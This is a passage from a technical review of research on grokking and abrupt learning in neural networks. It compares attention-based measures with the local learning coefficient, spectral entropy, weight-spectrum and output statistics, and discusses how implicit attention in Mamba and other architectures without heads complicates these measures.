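Re-initialising the heads lowered peak entropy spread by 0.038 on average across 20 pairs of runs, with a standard deviation of 0.043. The effect was clear at a weight decay of 0.05, where the reduction was 0.055, but not at 0.015. Clipping the weights lowered the peak by 0.017, which was not statistically significant. Re-initialising had a significantly larger effect than clipping at a weight decay of 0.05, but the difference was not significant when both weight decays were combined.

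All 20 networks with re-initialised heads still generalised. Their timing differed from the controls by 377 epochs on average, with a standard deviation of 1,282. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −220 to 980 epochs. Verma's fitted formula puts generalisation at about epoch 2,200 for a weight decay of 0.05, so the experiment can't rule out a delay of nearly half that length. Also, if any network had generalised before the intervention, re-initialising its heads could not have changed when it did so.

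The result fits the redundancy that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found. After training, removing any one second-layer head other than the strongest barely changed their network's accuracy. Accuracy was about 98% whether they removed only the strongest head or all the others. Losing two heads may therefore matter little when six others can do the same work, and re-initialised heads can also learn again.

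There is much less evidence that the size of the entropy spread causes the jump than that attention to the right places does. In the window-sum, linear-map and cellular-automaton tasks, directing attention to the correct positions greatly changed how soon the network learned. In Verma's experiment, reducing the spread had no demonstrated effect on whether or when the network generalised. The findings are compatible because entropy spread does not depend on where the heads attend.

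### Forecasting which runs will last

Verma also tested whether attention measures could predict if a network would go on to generalise and keep its accuracy, rather than never generalise or later collapse. Verma trained a classifier on measurements from epoch 1,000 of 998 runs to predict this outcome, not the time of the jump, and then applied it to 50 runs with new seeds and two weight decays absent from the training set, 0.025 and 0.04.

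Verma evaluated the classifier by its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three successful runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two failed runs score 0.6 and 0.2, the successful run scores higher in five of the six success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

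The best classifier had an AUC of 0.80 on the new runs. Verma had set a minimum of 0.85 in advance, and therefore describes the measures as correlated with the outcome but not predictors of it. With 50 runs, the standard error is at least about 0.06, so the test can't firmly distinguish 0.80 from 0.85.

Even a higher score would not have shown that attention measures forecast well, because the classifier's inputs also included weight decay, the size of the weights and test accuracy at epoch 1,000. Weight decay and weight size were the two most important inputs. Head similarity and the variation in entropy together accounted for 27.5% of total importance. Measuring what they add would require retraining the classifier without them and comparing the results. Some networks may also have generalised by epoch 1,000, in which case test accuracy would reveal part of the answer.

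### Forecasting when copying appears

Howe (2026) sets a more demanding test in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* by trying to predict when individual networks will learn to copy repeated sequences. The forecasts use the previous-token score, which tracks the first step of the induction circuit. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on a synthetic language with identical settings but different seeds, and they learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Aoyama and colleagues' formula can't explain this variation because it gives the same prediction for all runs with the same batch and context size.

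The highest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10 a median of 975 steps before copying appeared. Networks that reached this threshold earlier learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps. A high correlation alone doesn't show that a forecast is useful, because a measure that detects each jump only as it happens can still rank the networks perfectly.

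Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer. None reached the threshold, so the rule gave no false alarms. Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new networks. It predicted that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after a network reached the threshold. The prediction was correct for all ten seeds of a wider model and nine of ten seeds trained on a different synthetic language.

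The rule failed in a language that Howe designed to defeat it, where attending to the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. All ten networks that had no repetition to learn from reached the threshold, although none learned to copy. A previous-token head that is an excellent warning sign in one setting can therefore be worthless in another. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in copying. The combined rule ranked ten seeds perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

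The 975-step delay between the warning and copying also depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, a proportional rule worked better than a fixed delay, with copying appearing at about 1.19 times the warning step. Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the warning step and tested it at a new learning rate, where copying appeared within that range for all five seeds.

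However, this range is wide: for a warning at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, a span of 1,375 steps. The 30 original networks all learned to copy within 1,750 steps of one another, so with fixed training settings, the proportional rule is not much more precise than knowing when earlier runs learned. The rule is therefore most useful when the settings change.

### The need for a known pattern

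Every successful intervention or forecast in these experiments relied on a known target. In the synthetic tasks, the researchers derived the correct positions from the rule that generated the data. For Pythia, they took the positions from a later checkpoint, which is possible only after the ability has appeared. Howe relied on years of earlier work on the induction circuit.

A measure can also look more informative than it is when its target is derived from a trained network. In one task, Gopalani and Hu trained two-layer networks to count how often each number occurs. They measured attention progress only in the first layer, because only that layer had a consistent, interpretable pattern in trained networks. A measure defined from the final pattern has to be high at the end of training, whatever caused the loss to fall, so only the timing of its rise or an intervention can provide further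 evidence.

Networks can learn some tasks with more than one attention pattern. For example, they can learn modular addition with either uniform or input-dependent attention, so the share of attention on the two numbers being added would not show which method a network was learning.

Entropy and entropy spread can be computed without a target, but even in the linear-map task, researchers needed the hidden table to tell that a fall in entropy was progress. Baherwani and colleagues caution that their synthetic tasks have fixed positional patterns, and that patterns that depend on the text's content, such as induction, may behave differently. Howe notes that most of the abilities developers of large models would like to forecast have no known precursor to monitor.

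## Measures taken from weights, loss and representations

Researchers have also looked for signs of reorganisation outside the attention weights, in how the loss changes around the current parameters, how the hidden vectors vary, what the weight matrices look like, and what the network outputs. Several of these measures can be used without knowing which attention pattern to look for. Researchers have tried most of them on modular arithmetic, which makes them easier to compare with the attention measures.

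### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates a model's effective complexity from how the loss changes when the weights change slightly. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. If the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss, the solution takes little information to specify and the coefficient is low.

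The definition compares two volumes. One contains all nearby parameter settings whose loss is within *t* of the current loss, and the other contains those within *t*/2:

λ = −log₂ [volume(t/2) / volume(t)], as t approaches zero

With a single parameter *w* and a minimum at zero, the volume is just the width of an interval.

| Loss | Width where loss is below 0.01 | Width where loss is below 0.005 | Coefficient |
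|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.5 |
| w⁴ | 0.632 | 0.532 | 0.25 |
| 0 everywhere | The whole range | The whole range | 0 |

An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum therefore adds 0.5 per parameter, and flatter directions add less.

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a network with thousands of parameters, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, use this procedure:

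1. Take a checkpoint with parameters w* and compute its loss on *n* examples.
2. Starting from w*, take many small steps that combine the gradient of the loss, random noise and a pull back towards w*.
3. Average the loss over the points visited.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ, where β sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise.

estimate = nβ · (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

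The walk visits each point with a probability proportional to exp(−nβ · loss − (γ/2) · distance²), where γ is the strength of the pull. For a loss of w² and no pull, the average loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 0.5, which is the correct value. If nβ and γ are both 100, the pull lowers the estimate to 0.33. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings.

Wang and colleagues also note that the method assumes w* is a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and that nobody knows the true coefficient of a transformer. They trust the ordering of the estimates more than their values.

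### A coefficient for each head

Wang and colleagues introduced a version of the measure for parts of a network. To measure one head, they let the random walk change only that head's weights. They can also compute the loss on a particular type of data, such as computer code, to measure how much the head's weights matter for that data.

They applied this to a two-layer transformer without MLPs, trained on ordinary text. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, grouped the heads by function into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which help predict common sequences of three or four tokens. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with higher coefficients had memorised more sequences.

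The agreement is informative because Wang and colleagues had classified the heads separately, using their attention patterns and the effects of removing them. But they labelled every head that fitted no other type "multigram", and their main analysis follows one small model.

The coefficients also distinguished the two induction heads from each other. At the end of training, the heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a much higher value on code. Removing that head mainly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters. A prefix-matching score would not show this difference because it is computed on sequences of random tokens.

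### When dividing the work makes a model simpler

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) used the coefficient of a whole model to study how two heads come to specialise. Their one-layer transformer receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50 and outputs them in order. Each head learns to copy certain numbers from the unsorted list.

Training went through three stages:

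- In roughly the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose.
- Both then stayed fairly constant, while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers.
- Finally, the heads divided the numbers into separate ranges. The loss fell again and the LLC dropped moderately.

The final arrangement was therefore simpler as well as more accurate. It also appeared without weight decay, so it did not depend on an explicit penalty on large weights. However, in the final stage the loss did not improve on lists whose numbers were closer together than in training.

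Head similarity couldn't show whether the heads in Verma's networks were refining the solution when they separated after grokking. In the list-sorting model, loss and LLC fell together, which is evidence of refinement. The division between the heads was visible in the value and output matrices, which attention entropy and head similarity don't take into account.

Specialisation also depended on the training data. When Urdshals and Urdshals reduced the average gap between neighbouring numbers from about 4.7 to 2.2, one head gradually stopped copying the numbers it attended to and began to suppress them. Two heads can therefore specialise by counteracting each other as well as by dividing the task between them.

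### The direct comparison with entropy spread

Verma measured the LLC and entropy spread at the same 11 checkpoints of one modular addition run. Their correlation was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.82. Verma concludes that the measures are complementary, but the interval includes both zero and strong positive correlations.

With a correlation of 0.46, the interval would exclude zero only if there were at least 19 independent checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run aren't independent, because each network develops from the one before, so the true uncertainty is probably even larger. The checkpoints also ran from epoch 100 to 20,000, although networks with these settings generalised between epochs 100 and 200. At most one checkpoint preceded generalisation, so the comparison can't show which measure would detect it earlier.

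Verma presents this as a test against the per-head coefficient, but the reported correlation appears to use one coefficient for the whole network at each checkpoint. A more informative test would estimate a coefficient for each head, using several seeds and frequent checkpoints around the transition.

Such a test would take a lot of computation. Verma used three random walks of 200 samples each at every checkpoint, for a total of 600. Doing the same for each of the network's 32 heads would take 19,200 samples per checkpoint.

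### Spectral entropy of representations

A cheaper alternative is to measure how many directions the network's hidden vectors use. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, recorded the vectors just before the output layer for a fixed set of 512 training examples. Dividing each eigenvalue of the vectors' covariance matrix by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives shares pₖ, and for vectors of length *d*,

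spectral entropy = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ / log d

The result is 1 when the vectors vary equally in all directions and 0 when they vary along only one. Eigenvalues of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 0.875.

Although their formulas are similar, attention entropy describes how a head divides its attention among positions in one input, while spectral entropy describes how the hidden vectors differ from one input to another. In Yildirim's network with fixed attention, attention entropy is always at its maximum, but spectral entropy can still change as the MLP learns. Truong and colleagues call a fall in spectral entropy "entropy collapse", a term Zhai and colleagues use for an unrelated training instability.

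In one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%. At a width of 128, that is a fall from about 44 effective directions to 19. As spectral entropy fell, the main directions of variation more closely followed sine and cosine functions of the correct answer. The correlation between spectral entropy and the closeness of this match averaged −0.82.

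#### A threshold that moves

In Truong and colleagues' experiments, entropy averaged 0.609 at the moment networks generalised, and ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across individual networks. They treat 0.609 as a critical threshold that networks cross before they generalise, but some networks generalised while their entropy was still above it, as did three of the five in a repeat with five seeds. The threshold also depends on the task. For combining permutations of five objects, the average was 0.655.

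The reported lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which is triggered by a fall of more than 0.05 within a short window. On the permutation task, this rule gave a warning before generalisation in only five of ten runs.

They also fitted a formula for the number of training steps remaining:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 · (spectral entropy − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps, but the 95% range for a single run is about 6,000 steps either way. The paper's main reported error, 4.1%, applies one step before generalisation, when a rule that always predicted "the next step" would make almost no error. At the starting value of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, close to the average run of 14,360, so an early forecast may add little to the average duration. Truong and colleagues compared seven predictors but did not include the number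 of steps already taken.

To test whether the fall in entropy matters, researchers mixed each hidden vector with 10% of another example's vector during training. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, or about 8,300 when they also kept the overall size of the parameters on its usual course. Disturbing the representations therefore delays generalisation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. Mixing unrelated vectors shrinks their variance by about 18% in every direction, which leaves the shares pₖ nearly unchanged, so any change in entropy must come from how the network adapts to the disturbance. The mixing also makes each answer harder to read from its vector.

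Low spectral entropy doesn't guarantee generalisation. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that MLPs are poorly suited to forming the waves needed to generalise. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) contradicts this as a general explanation, because its MLPs generalised on modular addition using such waves. The five strongest frequencies accounted for about 75% of the energy in the MLPs' embeddings, compared with 98.5% in a transformer.

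#### Values that keep falling after generalisation

A value recorded at generalisation may still be changing. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix long after generalisation. Effective rank measures how many directions the embeddings use. In MLPs, it was three to five times higher at generalisation than at the end of training. Two settings had almost the same effective rank at generalisation, 46 and 48, but ended at about 42 and 12, so measuring only at generalisation would have missed the difference.

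The gap was smaller in transformers, at 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value. It also depended on layer normalisation. When a transformer generalised, 87% of the fall in rank was complete without layer normalisation, compared with 25% with it. Truong therefore recommends recording when a measure settles as well as when accuracy rises. The same check would be useful for head similarity and entropy spread, which also kept changing after Verma's networks had generalised.

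### Heavy tails in the weight matrices

Some measures can be computed from the saved parameters alone. Prakash and Martin compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N for each weight matrix W with N rows. In a trained network, a few of these eigenvalues are often much larger than the rest, and the number of eigenvalues of size λ falls off roughly as λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues.

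The table gives average exponents for a three-layer MLP trained on handwritten digits without weight decay. The last column follows from the formula for an ideal power law.

| Stage | Training steps | Average exponent | Tail eigenvalues over ten times the tail's starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generalisation | About 100,000 | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| Near the best test accuracy | About 1 million | 2.9 | 1.3% |
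| After the late collapse | About 10 million | 1.1 | 79% |

According to the method's theory, layers work best at an exponent of 2 and overfit below it. The measured average near the best accuracy was well above 2, so the trend is better supported than the exact value. The estimated exponent also depends strongly on where the tail starts, which the software chooses by best fit.

Prakash and Martin consider the exponent a secondary signal of late generalisation collapse. Their main signal is the "correlation trap", a large eigenvalue that remains after they randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix. For a random 512 × 128 matrix whose entries have variance σ², the largest eigenvalue should in theory be near 2.25σ². Since shuffling removes any structure in how the entries are arranged, an eigenvalue far above this limit must come from the values themselves, such as a few extremely large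 ones.

*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports trap counts for a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The network had no traps before or during the period of good generalisation. After average test accuracy had fallen from 97% to 68%, each of the seven matrices had between three and seven traps. The counts distinguish the collapsed network from one that has not yet generalised, although both fit the training data perfectly. They are totals for whole stages, so they don't show whether traps appear before accuracy falls.

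Verma found a different timing for the exponent. In the long training run that eventually collapsed, the exponent fell from 2.07 at the start to 1.39 by epoch 500, around the time the network generalised, and stayed at or below about 1.5. A rule that treated values below 2 as a sign of overfitting would have given a warning thousands of epochs too early.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Prakash and Martin warn that the exponent is unreliable in their modular addition transformer, where the power law covers almost all the eigenvalues and leaves no clear tail to fit. Verma's curve tracks the exponent instead of the traps, and it comes from one seed, with a coarser check on three. It therefore doesn't weaken the evidence that traps are a sign of late collapse, but the exponent alone is a poor warning sign for this task.

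### Statistics of the output

It is possible to study a network's outputs without access to its parameters or hidden vectors. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They tracked the average length of the words it generated, how many were real words, and how varied its vocabulary was. They also compared word statistics with a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events and has a variance equal to its mean. A variance below the mean indicates that the counts are more regular than independent random events would produce.

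These measures changed together early in training, as the output changed from fragments to coherent words, while the loss curves showed no obvious transition. This doesn't prove that anything changed abruptly inside the model, because counting whole words can make gradual progress look sudden. If each character is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, a five-letter word is correct with probability *q*⁵. A rise in *q* from 0.6 to 0.9 then raises the share of correct words from 8% to 59%. Hong and Hong argue that agreement among several continuous measures answers this objection, but they calculate all of those measures from whole words.

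*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) uses a model's output probabilities to detect when grokking begins. The method fits a simple rule for how these probabilities evolve and raises an alarm when the rule starts to predict badly. It raised an alarm in all four grokking runs of one comparison, but only two of the alarms came before test accuracy reached 99%. The false-positive rate was 0.50, which is too high for the alarm to be useful by itself.

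Outputs are more informative when the task is known. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measured how strongly the output scores of tiny networks followed a few frequencies. Across 42 networks for each modulus, this measure correlated with test accuracy at 0.37 for addition modulo 7 and 0.65 for addition modulo 10. The same measure applied to the embeddings showed almost no correlation. The networks had a width of only 16, and the useful structure existed in the circuit as a whole but was not visible in the embedding matrix.

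### Fourier signals before generalisation

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, looked for frequencies in the MLP of two-layer transformers. For each hidden unit, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all inputs with the same answer and found the strongest frequency in those averages. The score depends on how many units share the most common frequency. It is 1 when all units share it and 0 when it is no more common than it would be if the units were split evenly among the frequencies.

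A pattern that looks irregular when the answers are listed in numerical order can be a simple wave when they are listed in a different order. For multiplication modulo 7, that order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, which are the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their places in the list, counted from zero. For example, 2 is in place 2 and 6 is in place 3, and their product is 5, which is in place 5.

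Sivasankar compared such orders in 60 networks trained on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113. In 59 of them, the score reached 0.5 and stayed there for 500 steps with the powers order before it did with the natural or random orders. The powers order has a head start because untrained networks already score higher with it. When every order instead had to rise by the same amount above its untrained level, the powers order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each modulus. A flat curve can therefore mean that the researcher is looking for the wrong pattern, as it can with an attention pattern score.

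An earlier version of the paper described this kind of synchronisation as a cause of grokking and its earliest available predictor. Sivasankar has withdrawn both claims. The experiment behind the causal claim did not manipulate synchronisation, and coming before generalisation turned out to be weak evidence, because memorisation of the training data also came before generalisation in all 179 runs that grokked, and on average it came even earlier than synchronisation. Almost anything that changes while a network fits its training data will appear to predict grokking.

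The time of synchronisation also correlated only weakly with the time of generalisation (rank correlation 0.18). In eight of nine tasks, the delay between the two varied more across seeds than the time of generalisation itself, so adding the average delay to each network's synchronisation time would have given worse forecasts than always predicting the average generalisation time.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested a related signal on networks that never generalise. The signal is how close each unit's input weights are to a single wave, calculated by summing the fourth powers of their normalised Fourier components. A perfect wave has two equal components and scores 0.5, while unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03. The score rose before generalisation in nearly all the transformers that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that didn't. It also gave false alarms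 in all five MLPs trained on random labels, as entropy spread did in Verma's random-label runs.

### Costs and requirements

The table compares these measures with the attention measures.

| Measure | Computed from | Cost | Needs a known solution? | Defined without heads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy, entropy spread and head similarity | Attention weights | About 3% of running time for spread and similarity in Verma's small networks | No | No |
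| Attention pattern scores | Attention weights | Low, because the network already computes the weights | Yes, the positions to score | No |
| Local learning coefficient | Loss at many nearby parameter settings | High, with 600 samples per checkpoint in Verma's test | No | Yes |
| Per-head coefficient | Loss as one head's weights vary | High, with separate sampling for every head | No | No, though the method also works for other components |
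| Spectral entropy | Hidden vectors for a set of inputs | Less than 1% of running time in the networks of Truong and colleagues | No, but the threshold varies by task | Yes |
| Heavy-tail exponent and correlation traps | Weight matrices | Eigenvalues of each matrix, with no data or forward pass | No | Yes |
| Word statistics | Generated text | Generating a sample at each checkpoint | No, but it needs a way to recognise real words | Yes |
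| Shared frequencies in the MLP | Activations grouped by correct answer | A forward pass over all inputs | Yes, the mathematical structure of the task | Yes |

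## Why the measures do not carry over to networks without heads

Researchers calculate attention entropy, head similarity, entropy spread and pattern scores from tables of attention weights, which many neural networks don't produce. Some of those networks still learn abruptly, so researchers can use them to test whether abrupt learning depends on heads. Researchers can derive attention-like tables for a few of these networks, but the measures don't mean the same thing when calculated from such tables.

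### What the measures require

Shannon entropy applies to probability distributions, so attention entropy needs rows of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Pattern scores can be read as shares of attention only if the weights meet the same conditions. Head similarity and entropy spread compare heads, so they need a set of heads that do the same kind of job.

Some measures are also informative only if the weights depend on the input. In "7 2 9 4 7", an induction head should attend to the second position, but in "7 2 9 4 2" it should attend to the third. Fixed weights can't do both, so there is little for a prefix-matching score to measure. Comparing the mean entropy with the entropy of the averaged weights can reveal a head that switches between positions, but the two are always equal when the weights are fixed.

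### How other networks combine positions

An MLP receives its whole input at once, for example as the embeddings of two numbers joined into one vector. Each unit multiplies every entry by a fixed parameter, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function. The MLP has no step that assigns weights to positions.

An MLP-Mixer keeps a separate vector for each position, as a transformer does, but mixes the positions with learned parameters that are the same for every input and can be negative. In the original design, the mixing step is a small MLP with a nonlinear function between two matrices, so no single matrix describes how much each position affects another.

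An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a memory. At each step, a "forget gate" *f* determines how much of the old memory to keep and an "input gate" *i* determines how much of a new candidate *g* to add:

memoryₜ = fₜ · memoryₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

A gated recurrent network computes every candidate and gate partly from its previous output, so the candidate at position 10 already contains information from the nine positions before it. Multiplying out the gates shows how much of each candidate survives, but the resulting weight on position 10 does not measure the contribution of token 10 alone.

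Linear attention drops softmax but keeps a transformer's heads, queries and keys. Some versions still produce attention weights that form a probability distribution, because they use only non-negative scores and divide them by their sum.

Mamba is a state space model, which reads tokens in order and updates a memory called the state. Its update is simple enough for researchers to derive an exact table of how much each position influences the others.

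| Network | Do the weights form a distribution? | Are there comparable heads? | Do the weights depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with softmax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MLP | No weights on positions | No | No |
| MLP-Mixer | No | No | No |
| LSTM | No | No | The gates do, but they don't give weights on single tokens |
| Linear attention | Only in some versions | Yes | Yes |
| Mamba | No | It has channels instead | Yes |

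### Grokking without heads

Verma trained an MLP, an LSTM and a Mamba network, each with four layers, on addition modulo 97. Each network trained for 10,000 epochs, with ten seeds at each of seven weight decays. The table shows how many of the ten seeds generalised.

| Weight decay | MLP | LSTM | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
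| 0.03 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.07 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The MLP, LSTM and Mamba networks all have a boundary between memorising and generalising, as the transformer does. The fitted values are 0.0511 for the MLP (95% confidence interval 0.0495 to 0.0591), 0.0365 for the LSTM (0.0299 to 0.0473) and 0.0144 for Mamba (0.0106 to 0.0159). The transition therefore doesn't depend on heads. Verma notes that head similarity and entropy spread aren't directly defined in these networks, so a change in either can't be a general cause of grokking. Such a change could still be part of how a transformer groks.

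The order of the three boundaries is much harder to interpret, because the networks differ in size as well as design. The LSTM has 7.68 million parameters, about nine times as many as the small transformer's 0.82 million. Mamba has 0.96 million, and the paper gives no figure for the MLP. The MLP's boundary is also less precise than its interval suggests, because only one setting gave mixed results and Verma tested nothing between 0.05 and 0.07. The estimate therefore depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

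The boundary also varies within one architecture. A Mamba network with half as many channels had a boundary of 0.0163. The full-sized network had a boundary of 0.0191 on multiplication, and the interval for that boundary doesn't overlap the one for addition.

Mamba's boundary on addition is close to the transformer's headline value of 0.0158, but that value comes from a different training schedule. The four-operation runs, which also lasted 10,000 epochs, gave 0.0077 for the small transformer. Neither comparison is well controlled, and Verma doesn't claim that the two architectures share a mechanism.

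### Deriving attention from Mamba's recurrence

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to rewrite Mamba's update as a form of attention. A Mamba layer splits each token's vector into channels, which are single numbers, and processes each channel separately. For one channel with a state of a single number *h*, the update and output are

hₜ = aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + bₜ · xₜ

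yₜ = cₜ · hₜ

Here *x* is the input, *a* sets how much of the old state is kept, *b* sets how strongly the current token enters the state, and *c* sets how the layer reads the state out. The layer computes *a*, *b* and *c* from each token. A learned step size links *a* and *b*, so a larger step makes the channel keep less of its old state and add more of the current token.

If the state starts at zero, substituting each line into the next gives

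y₁ = c₁b₁ · x₁

y₂ = c₂a₂b₁ · x₁ + c₂b₂ · x₂

y₃ = c₃a₃a₂b₁ · x₁ + c₃a₃b₂ · x₂ + c₃b₃ · x₃

Each output is a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs, as in attention. The weights form the implicit attention matrix, whose entry for reading position *i* and source position *j* is

M(i, j) = cᵢ · (aᵢ · aᵢ₋₁ · … · aⱼ₊₁) · bⱼ

In this formula, *c* resembles a query and *b* a key, and the product of the *a* terms is the share of the state at *j* that remains at *i*. Later positions don't influence earlier ones, so the matrix has zeros where a transformer applies a causal mask.

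Suppose *a* is 0.8 at the second token and 0.5 at the third, *b* is 1.5, −0.4 and 0.1 at the three tokens, and *c* is 1 at the third. The third row is then

(0.5 × 0.8 × 1.5, 0.5 × (−0.4), 0.1) = (0.6, −0.2, 0.1)

The derivation is exact for this part of the layer. But the row contains a negative entry and sums to 0.5, so it isn't a probability distribution.

Mamba also has far more matrices than a transformer. Each layer of Verma's Mamba expands a width of 128 fourfold to 512 channels, and each channel has its own implicit matrix. A layer of Verma's small transformer has eight matrices, one per head. Calculating head similarity would mean comparing 130,816 pairs of channels per layer instead of 28 pairs of heads. Each channel's state also has 16 entries, and the channel's matrix is the sum of 16 inner matrices, which could be compared instead.

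The channels of a Mamba layer are less independent than attention heads. Each head has its own query and key matrices, but Ali and colleagues point out that the channels share the equivalents of these and differ only in their step sizes and rates of forgetting. Some similarity among channels is therefore built in, so a high similarity value needn't mean that they converged during training.

### What the signs do to entropy

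The obvious way to get an entropy from such a matrix is to take absolute values and divide by their sum. Changing *b* at the second token from −0.4 to 0.4 in the example gives the row (0.6, 0.2, 0.1). The original and changed rows both normalise to (0.667, 0.222, 0.111), with an entropy of 0.849 nats.

They nevertheless compute different things. If the inputs are 1, 3 and 1, the first row gives

0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

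and the second gives

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3

In the first case, the second token cancels what the channel stored from the first token, while in the second case it adds to it. A channel could change from one case to the other during training with no effect on its entropy.

*Integral Transformer* (2025) compares transformer variants whose attention weights can be negative. It uses another convention, subtracting the smallest weight in a row from all the others before dividing by the sum. On average, 50% of heads in one variant and 41% in another gave the starting token a negative weight, so the problem of negative weights can also arise in networks with heads.

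| Convention | Entropy of (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) | Entropy of (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| Squares | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Subtract the smallest weight | 0.586 | 0.451 |

The last convention separates the two rows, but it treats the smallest weight as zero even when that weight is a large negative number. It is undefined for a row of equal weights, because the row becomes all zeros. It also changes the entropy of ordinary softmax rows. For example, the entropy of the row for "=" in "5 8 =" would drop from 0.832 to 0.517 nats.

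Averaging can also hide a token's influence. Ali and colleagues average the matrices of all channels in a layer to get one map. If two channels have the rows above, their average is (0.6, 0, 0.1), so the second token has zero weight in the average even though both channels use it.

Dividing each row by its sum also hides how much the row contributes. The rows (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.06, 0.02, 0.01) have the same entropy after this division, but the second passes on a tenth as much. This problem doesn't arise with softmax, where every row sums to 1, but in Mamba the sum can shrink as the channel's state decays.

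### Mamba-2 has heads of a kind

Mamba-2, a later version, groups channels into heads. All the channels in a head share one rate of forgetting at each token, and therefore one implicit matrix, which leaves far fewer matrices to compare. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) writes each entry as the product of two factors:

M(i, j) = decay from j to i × (query at i · key at j)

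The second factor is the same kind of match that a transformer computes. The paper explains that Mamba-2 multiplies each match by a decay that reduces the weight of older tokens, instead of normalising the rows. Entries can still be negative, and in the standard design the heads still share their query and key equivalents. Head similarity is therefore easier to compute in Mamba-2, but not directly comparable with a transformer's.

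The decay also affects how to interpret entropy. Suppose every query-key match is equally strong and a head retains 90% of its state at each step. Over a long sequence, its normalised weights have an entropy of 3.25 nats, or about 26 effective positions. If it retains only 50%, the entropy is 1.39 nats, or four positions. Entropy falls because the state decays faster, even though the head hasn't learned to select anything.

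For both versions, the matrix depends on how much of the layer it includes. Before the state update, a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and a gate later rescales the output. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) includes these steps in one larger matrix, along with the normalisation after the gate for Mamba-2. A matrix for the state update alone can make it look as if the layer uses only the current token, even though the convolution has already mixed in the previous one.

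### Testing function instead

Researchers can avoid these choices by intervening on the network and checking how its answers change. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, did this on associative recall. The network sees pairs of keys and values followed by one of the keys, and must give the matching value:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

Two-layer networks of several architectures were trained on sequences of 32 pairs, then tested to find out where each network stores the link between "C" and "3".

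1. Run the network on the original sequence and save its internal vectors.
2. Replace the first "C" with another token, which makes the correct answer very unlikely.
3. Run this corrupted sequence again, but put back the saved vector at one position as it enters the second layer.
4. Check whether the correct answer becomes likely again.

If restoring the vector at "3" repairs the answer, the first layer had already copied the key's identity to the value, which is the first step of the induction circuit. If restoring the vector at the final "C" repairs it, the first layer had already retrieved the answer.

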